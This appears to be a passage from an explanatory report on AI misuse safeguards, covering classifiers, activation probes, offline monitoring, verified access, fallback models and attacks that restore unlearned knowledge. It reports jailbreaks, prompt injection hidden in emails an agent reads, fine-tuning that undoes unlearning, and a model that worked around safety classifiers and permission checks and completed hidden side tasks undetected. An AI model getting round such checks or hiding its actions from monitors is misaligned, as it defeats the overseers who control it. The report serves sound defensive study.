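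Sharma and colleagues made their first prototype by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it guarded. They then switched to classifiers made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they estimated increased the computing needed to serve Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7 percent.

### Checking the answer together with the question

An answer can look harmless by itself but be plainly harmful when read with the question, and an output classifier given only the answer will miss such cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens in the answer together with everything that came before, as the model writes. It needed no special training, since the existing input classifier worked well when given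 the answer too.

Testers trying to break the system found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as before. The safeguards cost 50 percent more to run than the previous generation, because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller one that had checked the answers.

Some outside evidence supports taking context into account. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of AI agents at work. In some transcripts, a third party had hidden a malicious instruction in material the agent read, such as an email. Monitors that assessed what the agent then did scored 0.99, where the score is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

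### Screening everything cheaply

Most traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues next built a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms use extra computing time but don't lead directly to refusals.

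In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage, and the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one. Suppose screening an exchange takes 1 unit of compute and a full check takes 3. For every 100 exchanges, screening takes 100 units and full checks take 30, so screening accounts for 77 percent of the total, which matches the share they report. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage classifier. To save much more, they needed a way to screen with less compute.

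### How a probe works

They found it in linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

p(harmful) = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

ψₜ is the list of the model's activations at token t, from all layers joined end to end. W is an equally long list of learned weights, and W·ψₜ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b is also learned. The function σ turns the score zₜ, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives a probability of one half.

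One odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless conversation. To prevent false alarms of this kind, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a window of the last M tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M (with m = M)

They average the probe's scores over a window of 16 tokens. Suppose that one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2 each. Without averaging, the probe would put the probability of harm above 99.9 percent at the token that scores 8. With averaging, the score is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20 percent. If all sixteen tokens score a moderate 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88 percent. The probe therefore responds more to sustained signs of harm than to isolated ones. In live use, they replace the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the service then needs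 to store only one number between tokens.

Another difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless words and only one becomes harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the token's average score and τ is set to 1. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore barely penalised for rating the opening as harmless, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation dominates the loss.

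Reading the activations takes little extra computation because the guarded model has to compute them anyway. The probe adds one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

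Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break their safeguards, and it did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a probe is harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations.

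Google DeepMind's experience is less encouraging on that point. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work that led Google to deploy probes against cyberattack requests in its Gemini models, but they write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probe's design also mattered a good deal. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99 percent of the harmful requests in very long inputs, where a few harmful words have little effect on the average. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest average over any ten-token window, missed 3 percent.

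Google's results agree with Anthropic's on cost, though. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes made fewer errors than earlier designs and cost over 10,000 times less than using a language model as the monitor. They also built a cascade, but theirs uses the language model only when the probe's score is neither very high nor very low. With the language model used in about 8 percent of cases, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

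A service may need many probes, such as one for each kind of misuse. *GateWatch* (2026) proposes running large numbers of them in parallel as small lookup tables with rules people can read. The most accurate probe in its comparison had no readable rule, so a developer may have to choose between accuracy and being able to explain why the system flagged someone.

### What the whole system costs

In the latest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. They tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, and about 5.5 percent of that traffic reached the classifier.

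The table compares the computing that each generation of safeguards needs, leaving out the cost of the guarded model.

| Safeguards | Cost if separate classifiers = 100 | Cost if exchange classifier = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 100 |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8 | 19 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 2.3 |

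Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the exchange classifier, the version that needed the most. Compared with the earlier separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Neither figure measures how much computing the new system adds to running a model, which Anthropic estimates at roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4's traffic. The percentage would be lower for a model that needs more computing, because the same classifier would add proportionally less. The 29-fold reduction can't be applied directly to the 23.7 percent overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported, which would give 0.8 percent, because the separate classifiers in Cunningham and colleagues' table used a smaller output classifier.

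These figures largely resolve Zou and colleagues' complaint that filters are expensive. Unlearning still adds no cost per request, but a 1 percent saving is unlikely to determine which approach a developer chooses.

### The slower second line

Offline monitors examine stored conversations, so developers can use larger and slower models for them than for real-time classifiers, which have to keep up with the model as it writes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes offline monitoring as a backstop. It can't stop an answer the user has already received, but it shows how often misuse gets past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers flag harmless requests. It can also reveal new jailbreaks, which the developer can use to retrain the classifiers. Anthropic supplements this monitoring by paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets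 for jailbreaks, and for stolen credentials that would give access to less restricted models.

Disabling a capability produces no such evidence. If an attacker gets gibberish from an unlearned model and gives up, the developer learns nothing about the attempt unless somebody is also monitoring the traffic.

Monitoring can also catch misconduct by the model itself, which Barez and colleagues hoped to make harder by removing knowledge. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. But it also found that the model was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

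Records also let the developer act against accounts, not only individual requests. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts against a detector that catches 99.9 percent of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, but will also set off about 999 alarms. If the service bans an account after ten alarms, the attacker's chance of success with any one account is about 1 percent. The attacker would need around a hundred accounts to have the same 63 percent chance.

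Finding a jailbreak seems to take many attempts. In Anthropic's public contest in February 2025, 339 people got past the classifiers on at least one question, and together they held more than 300,000 chats, nearly 900 each. Anthropic notes that outside a contest it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. Bans are much less useful against people who copy someone else's jailbreak, because they may succeed on the first attempt. A virologist doing legitimate work could also easily set off the classifiers repeatedly, so someone would have to review the cases before banning anybody.

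Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, in which each request may look innocent. To detect this, the developer has to keep conversations for a time. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable class of models to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously did not keep. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each access is logged. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Flagged conversations can be kept for up to two years, according to *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* in the trade publication CX Today.

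Finding a pattern afterwards may be too late if the model is acting as an agent. Banning the account won't bring back stolen data that the agent has already sent to an attacker. Pramod and colleagues also tested their monitors on tasks in which the harm was spread over many innocent-looking steps. The monitors that assessed the agent's actions were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, scoring 0.95. But all the monitors did poorly when an alarm counted as a success only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal.

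Disabling a capability avoids one drawback of storing conversations, because nobody has to keep or read users' messages to run an unlearned model. Many of Anthropic's business customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company began to introduce in fall 2026. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The arrangement should suit a bank that is worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. It offers less protection if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the people who receive the alerts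 may be the ones responsible.

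## The case for using detection to decide when a capability is switched off

Disabling a capability takes it away from legitimate users too, and detecting misuse often requires guessing a user's intent. Supporters of a third position want to avoid both problems by combining the two defences. Detection would only need to identify that a request touches a dangerous subject, a check outside the conversation would establish who sent it, and the service would switch the capability off for anyone who had not passed the check.

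### Checking the person as well as the request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine designer and someone trying to alter a virus to escape the immune system need to know this. The rest of the conversation may not help to tell them apart, because the user can invent a laboratory, a job or a permission. More capable models don't necessarily resist such claims better. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

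Under Wybitul's proposal, the developer and specialists sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, then decide what proof a user needs for each. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing might require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the content belongs to a restricted category. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials and either allows the answer or shows the user what proof is missing. When the classifier's result is uncertain, the system can let the model finish but log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

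By default, the system refuses restricted questions from anyone without the necessary credentials, even if the questions look innocent. The classifier therefore only has to identify a question's subject, which should be easier than identifying the user's intention. However, legitimate users have to prove who they are. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, although most of the burden would fall on one profession.

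Wybitul's most defensible claim is that offering verification only for requests a service already refuses leaves no legitimate user worse off. Such users can either accept the refusal, as now, or get verified and receive an answer. The change could still reduce safety, because some people whom the service used to refuse will now get answers. Wybitul replies that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, so the argument depends on how good the checks are.

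Commercial identity checks cost less than two dollars per user, and Wybitul expects them mainly to deter misuse and to leave a trail for investigators. They establish a user's identity but not their intent. They may also be weak against organised groups. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to build another model) often involves thousands of fake accounts. A group that can run that many accounts may also be able to obtain some identities.

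A biosafety certificate is harder to obtain, and a novice working alone probably couldn't get one. But it only shows that the holder can handle pathogens safely, so the staff of a state weapons programme might well qualify. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Requiring certificates also excludes legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue them, though Wybitul suggests approving these researchers manually. Linking real identities to questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

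The proposal also assumes a classifier that can sort content by risk, and Wybitul did not test one. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would avoid the need to classify answers, because an unverified user's model would lack the dangerous knowledge. But a developer might have to maintain dozens of models. Removable modules inside a single model could also keep the knowledge from unverified users, though Wybitul's version of them is entirely theoretical. The remaining option is ordinary classifiers, which are often less capable than the model they guard, and attackers can exploit the difference.

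Another assumption is that harmful knowledge divides into parts, some of which few legitimate users need. This has some support in chemistry, where the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the precursors of weapons separately from the weapons. In cybersecurity, Anthropic has distinguished finding a flaw from writing a program to exploit it. But penetration testers need to do both, so the division doesn't help with them, and the decision to give them access depends entirely on vetting.

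### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic applied a version of this idea in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model under different safeguards. It released Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software, and Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models.

Anthropic (2026) says in the system card for the two models that the handling of a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches Fable. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees which model answered. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help pages. Software that calls Fable directly gets a refusal and a reason by default, but its developer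 can choose to have flagged requests sent to a weaker model.

This approach uses detection to decide when to disable a capability. A classifier has to recognise the request, but Opus 4.8 then answers it, and its weights don't contain the stronger capability. Someone who gets past Opus 4.8's own safeguards can extract only what Opus 4.8 can do. Consistent with this, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 did far better on skills such as exploit development. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on the tasks, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

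Fallback also makes false positives less harmful, because a harmless user gets a fairly good answer instead of none. The developer can therefore use a more sensitive classifier. Suppose the benefit of stopping a harmful request is 99 times the loss from refusing a harmless one. The service should then flag any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful, because at 1 percent the expected benefit (0.01 × 99) equals the expected loss (0.99 × 1). If a harmless user loses only a fifth as much from a fallback as from a refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.2 percent. This assumes the weaker model gives attackers no help. If it gives them a third as much help as the stronger one, the threshold is about 0.3 percent.

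The design works only while the fallback model is clearly weaker in the relevant subject. In Anthropic's benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, most flagged biology tasks went to Opus 5, but flagged cybersecurity tasks still went to the older Opus 4.8. Newer Opus models may be too capable for this role. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark, between Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 percent and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3 percent. In a test of protein design, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent, between Mythos 5.1 at 79.1 percent and Mythos 5.2 at 85.1 percent. To keep fallback working, a developer has to retain an older model or put classifiers on the fallback model too, as Anthropic does with its recent Opus models.

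Older models also tend to have weaker defences of their own. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) argues that fallback sends the most dangerous-looking requests to the less robust model. The evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, in which attackers tried to make the model misbehave while it worked as an agent. In one test, 64 percent of requests fell back to a weaker model. These accounted for every successful attack, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback model.

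These numbers don't measure how Fable 5.1 would have handled the most suspicious requests, because the classifiers had already diverted those to weaker models. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos 5.1, which paddo also quotes, is more informative. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. An attacker who succeeds this way still doesn't get the stronger model's hacking skill, which the fallback is meant to withhold. But a user whose agent follows an attacker's instructions is no better off if the agent runs on an older model.

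### Who gets the capability back

Anthropic restores the restricted capabilities to vetted users through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, introduced in October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
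| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its business registration. For Red Team access, a company's own testing team must document the company's security programme and provide evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government.

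Several requirements address the risk of someone else using an approved account. Organisations in the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and replace access keys at least every seven days. An approved firm needs separate permission to use the models for client work. If it offers that work as a managed service, clients may see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

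The checks are much stricter than a two-dollar identity check, but they still cover the applicant rather than each request. Anthropic learns that a firm tests systems for a living, but it can't confirm from a prompt that the owner of a particular system agreed to a test, so it keeps some detection in place for vetted users too. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse.

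The life sciences programme grants access by subject. A vetted biologist gets Mythos with looser biology safeguards but all other safeguards on, so someone cleared to design proteins isn't also cleared to write exploits. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August 2026. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, the kind of geographical exclusion Wybitul warned about.

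OpenAI has similar arrangements. In biology, it offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety controls, security and intended use, and its models then give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. In cybersecurity, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that one of the models offered to vetted users, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuses less than usual. This is closer to Wybitul's idea of separate models than to Anthropic's fallback. Kramár and colleagues describe probes that Google has deployed for Gemini. These could serve as the detector in such a scheme, but their work covers the accuracy and cost of detection, not exemptions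 for vetted users.

Selective access means that Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). A company they turn down may have to defend itself with a weaker model than its competitors use.

### A switch that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that worked differently from the others, a detector for requests about frontier model development, such as designing specialised chips or building the infrastructure for large training runs. Anthropic added it because it was concerned that the model would help other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the first version of the system card, in which Anthropic said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

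Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but less effectively. Anthropic planned to weaken these answers by modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations, or fine-tuning a small number of weights. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. As with fallback, a detector triggered the safeguard, but this one suppressed the capability inside Fable itself, and the user had no way to tell a deliberately limited answer from an ordinary mistake.

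Researchers and developers objected strongly. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called degrading the model's performance without telling users "shockingly hostile". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though they were frustrating, and mainly criticizes the hidden filter.

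Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. According to the system card's revision notes, dated June 11, 2026, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic also deleted the word "further" from one passage to make clear that this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. It removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier version, but kept the account of the welfare concerns that version had raised.

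Anthropic's reasons for changing its mind are not in the notes but in its public statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard because it wanted to release the model quickly. People can see which requests trigger a visible safeguard and probe it, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one could also be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic now called this the wrong trade-off because users should be able to see what safeguards apply to them and why. It warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

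The blogger thezvi agrees that visible fallback makes evasion much easier, but thinks the hidden version did more harm because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. On this view, visible fallbacks on 0.3 percent of requests would disrupt users less than hidden limits on 0.03 percent. This comparison is a judgement rather than a measurement. Visibility also has a practical advantage, because users can report a mistaken flag only if they know about it, and Anthropic uses those reports to tune its classifiers.

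### What supporters of either defence alone object to

Supporters of disabling object that this approach depends entirely on the classifier. If it misses five harmful requests in a hundred, those five reach the full model, however weak the fallback is. Anthropic concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic retrained a classifier to block a reported bypass, a repair that would have been unnecessary if the model had lacked the capability. Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

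Supporters of detection can object that when the classifier is too broad and vetting is slow, the people the developer meant to preserve a capability for lose it. In August 2026, two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, except for the first few participants in its access programme.

The combination is no better than detection alone at preventing misuse of published or stolen weights, because the identity check and the switch to a weaker model also run on the developer's computers. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. One developer's access rules also don't bind other developers. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands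 Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

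## How much training brings back a capability removed from a finished model

The protection that RMU, circuit breakers or TAR can give a published or stolen model depends first on whether the method deletes knowledge or hides it. An attacker can usually restore hidden knowledge with far less training than a model needs to learn the subject from scratch.

### A test for hidden knowledge

The idea of retraining a model on some forgotten facts and asking about the others comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if

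I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would not have been predictably different.

Nobody can calculate how much training would bring back a capability removed from a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They make a model unlearn a set of facts that are unrelated to each other, retrain it on some of them (T), and test it on the rest (V), which it can't learn from T. The unlearning treated T and V alike, so if it only trained the model not to output facts of this kind, retraining on T tends to bring back V too.

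Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The model had learned three of their four sets of facts in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. They tried three removal methods: RMU, one that trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and one that trains it on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5 percent.

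The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88 percent for every method on all three sets. The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. For example, if the original model scores 75 percent and the unlearned one 66 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent. After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, the scores are 50 and 41, so the unlearned model has kept 82 percent.

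Deeb and Roger increased the strength of the unlearning method RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25 percent, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore can't explain why RMU failed to delete these facts.

They also checked the test itself, using invented names with random birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on V after retraining on T, so T contained very little information about V. For the opposite check, they made a model that certainly still had the knowledge by teaching it the birthdays through changes to only the first half of its layers, then applying unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent.

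The birthdays also produced the one exception to the main result. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied the three methods, RMU failed again, but the other two had recovery rates below 35 percent. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25 percent, so these two methods seem to have deleted most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than pretraining does, which makes the changes easier to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model will be too optimistic about removing dangerous knowledge, which generally comes from pretraining.

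The test can show that unlearning failed but can't prove that it succeeded, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't work for skills such as coding and is better suited to biology than to hacking.

### Ten harmless examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with much less training. They compared the RMU version of Zephyr-7B published by the method's inventors with two versions they trained themselves. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), a general-purpose unlearning method. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of refusal training, and learned to refuse questions about the same dangerous subjects. They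 then fine-tuned each model on ten harmless examples that did not contain the forgotten knowledge.

The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions, in percent. The original model scored 64.4, and guessing would score 25.

| Safeguard | Before any attack | After training on ten harmless examples | After altering activations, with no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
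| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 50.7 |

Ten examples can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so nearly all the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. The last column also supports this, because Łucki and colleagues left the weights unchanged and altered the activations while the model was running, which can only bring out knowledge the weights still hold. Training on a thousand harmless examples restored all three models fully. The ten-example training barely reduced general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

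RMU did worse here than ordinary refusal training, although its inventors had presented unlearning as the stronger protection. It was better at hiding knowledge from someone who only inspects the activations. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the models' intermediate layers, they scored 48.2 percent with the refusal-trained model but only 31.8 percent with the RMU model.

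Łucki and colleagues also revisited the automated search for jailbreaks, which had produced only gibberish from an RMU model after 2,500 steps. An improved search found a piece of text that raised the biology score to 53.9 percent when added to the questions. The earlier search had therefore failed because it was too weak, not because the knowledge was absent. The improved search requires access to the weights, which users of a hosted model don't have.

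These are 2024 results on small models, but researchers have since found the same weakness in newer methods.

### Whether the recovery is real

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some relearning tests put substantial new information into the model, so the tests may show less than they seem to. This is less of a problem for Deeb and Roger, who measured how much the facts used for retraining revealed about the held-out facts, or for an attack that uses ten harmless examples.

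*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared unlearned models with a model retrained from scratch without the data to be unlearned. The experiments appear to involve image classifiers rather than language models. Relearning attacks restored accuracy across a wide variety of unlearning methods, while the retrained model stayed at 50 percent. This difference is good evidence, at least in that setting, that the unlearned models still held hidden knowledge.

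Another objection is that a model can score well on multiple-choice questions without being able to write a coherent answer. Łucki and colleagues counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, reported that only 40 to 47 percent of the recovered answers looked genuine when someone read them. The rest contained contradictory reasoning or broken text.

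This objection does little to support the claim that unlearning deletes knowledge, because a model with none of that knowledge left in its weights couldn't pick the right option 60 percent of the time. But it does mean that an attacker who wants usable instructions may need more than ten training examples, first to bring the knowledge back and then to make the model write fluently about it.

### How far tamper resistance has come

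TAR was supposed to make removed capabilities much harder to restore. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that it was the first method to prove robust to the attacks they considered, and that progress on tamper resistance is tractable. Outside researchers were more sceptical. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) examined several such methods in case studies and cautioned against relying too heavily on them in their current state. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) concluded that attackers can easily undo even defences designed to resist tampering. According to Łucki and colleagues, that paper tested a range of existing attacks on eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all eight vulnerable to some extent.

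*Model Tampering Attacks* also recommends tampering as a test developers could run before releasing an important model. Few developers do this. In their 2026 review of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

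The review also gives the best summary of how much training these safeguards withstand. Casper and colleagues write that attackers have consistently undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other people attack these defences, the best result that Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks because the units differ. At 16 examples a step, 500 steps use 8,000 examples. The studies behind these figures date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't cover the newest methods.

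Several hundred training steps is a real improvement on a few dozen, but it still takes an attacker very little compute. The methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency for ordinary users, as TAR does. Circuit breakers resist fine-tuning poorly, but they stop a model from using dangerous text in the prompt, which filtering the training data can't do. Casper and colleagues note that this protection doesn't survive tampering either.

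Nearly all this evidence comes from fine-tuning. Attackers can change a model in other ways, such as merging it with another or compressing it. Casper and colleagues write that nobody has yet studied these as attacks on tamper-resistant methods. They think training against a wider range of attacks might help. They also say that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply from a finished model by any method.

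### Re-applying the unlearning on a hosted model

If fine-tuning reverses unlearning, a developer who still holds the weights can apply the unlearning again, as RMU's inventors recommended. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an unlearning method, K-FADE, that includes a way to do this with little compute.

K-FADE looks for a change in the weights that makes the model much worse at predicting dangerous text while barely affecting what it does with harmless text. Let g be the direction in which the weights should move to suppress the dangerous text fastest. Let G be a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output on harmless text is to each change in the weights. If the weights move by δ, the output on harmless text changes by about ½ δᵀGδ. The method moves the weights in the direction

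δ ∝ G⁻¹g,

which gives the most suppression for a given amount of side effect.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (1, 1). Its behavior on harmless text is 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving both weights by 1 gives a suppression of 2 (1 + 1) and a side effect of ½(100 + 1), or 50.5. K-FADE instead moves the weights in the direction (0.01, 1). A move of about (0.02, 1.98) gives the same suppression with a side effect of about 2. In a real model, G would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, which would make it far too large to store, so McKinney and colleagues use an approximation.

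K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.3 to 30.1 percent and its cybersecurity score from 44.7 to 27.7 percent, about as much as RMU did. MMLU fell from 58.4 to 57.2 percent. K-FADE's advantage over RMU was smaller side effects, as it changed the model's output on 30,000 everyday instructions a little over half as much.

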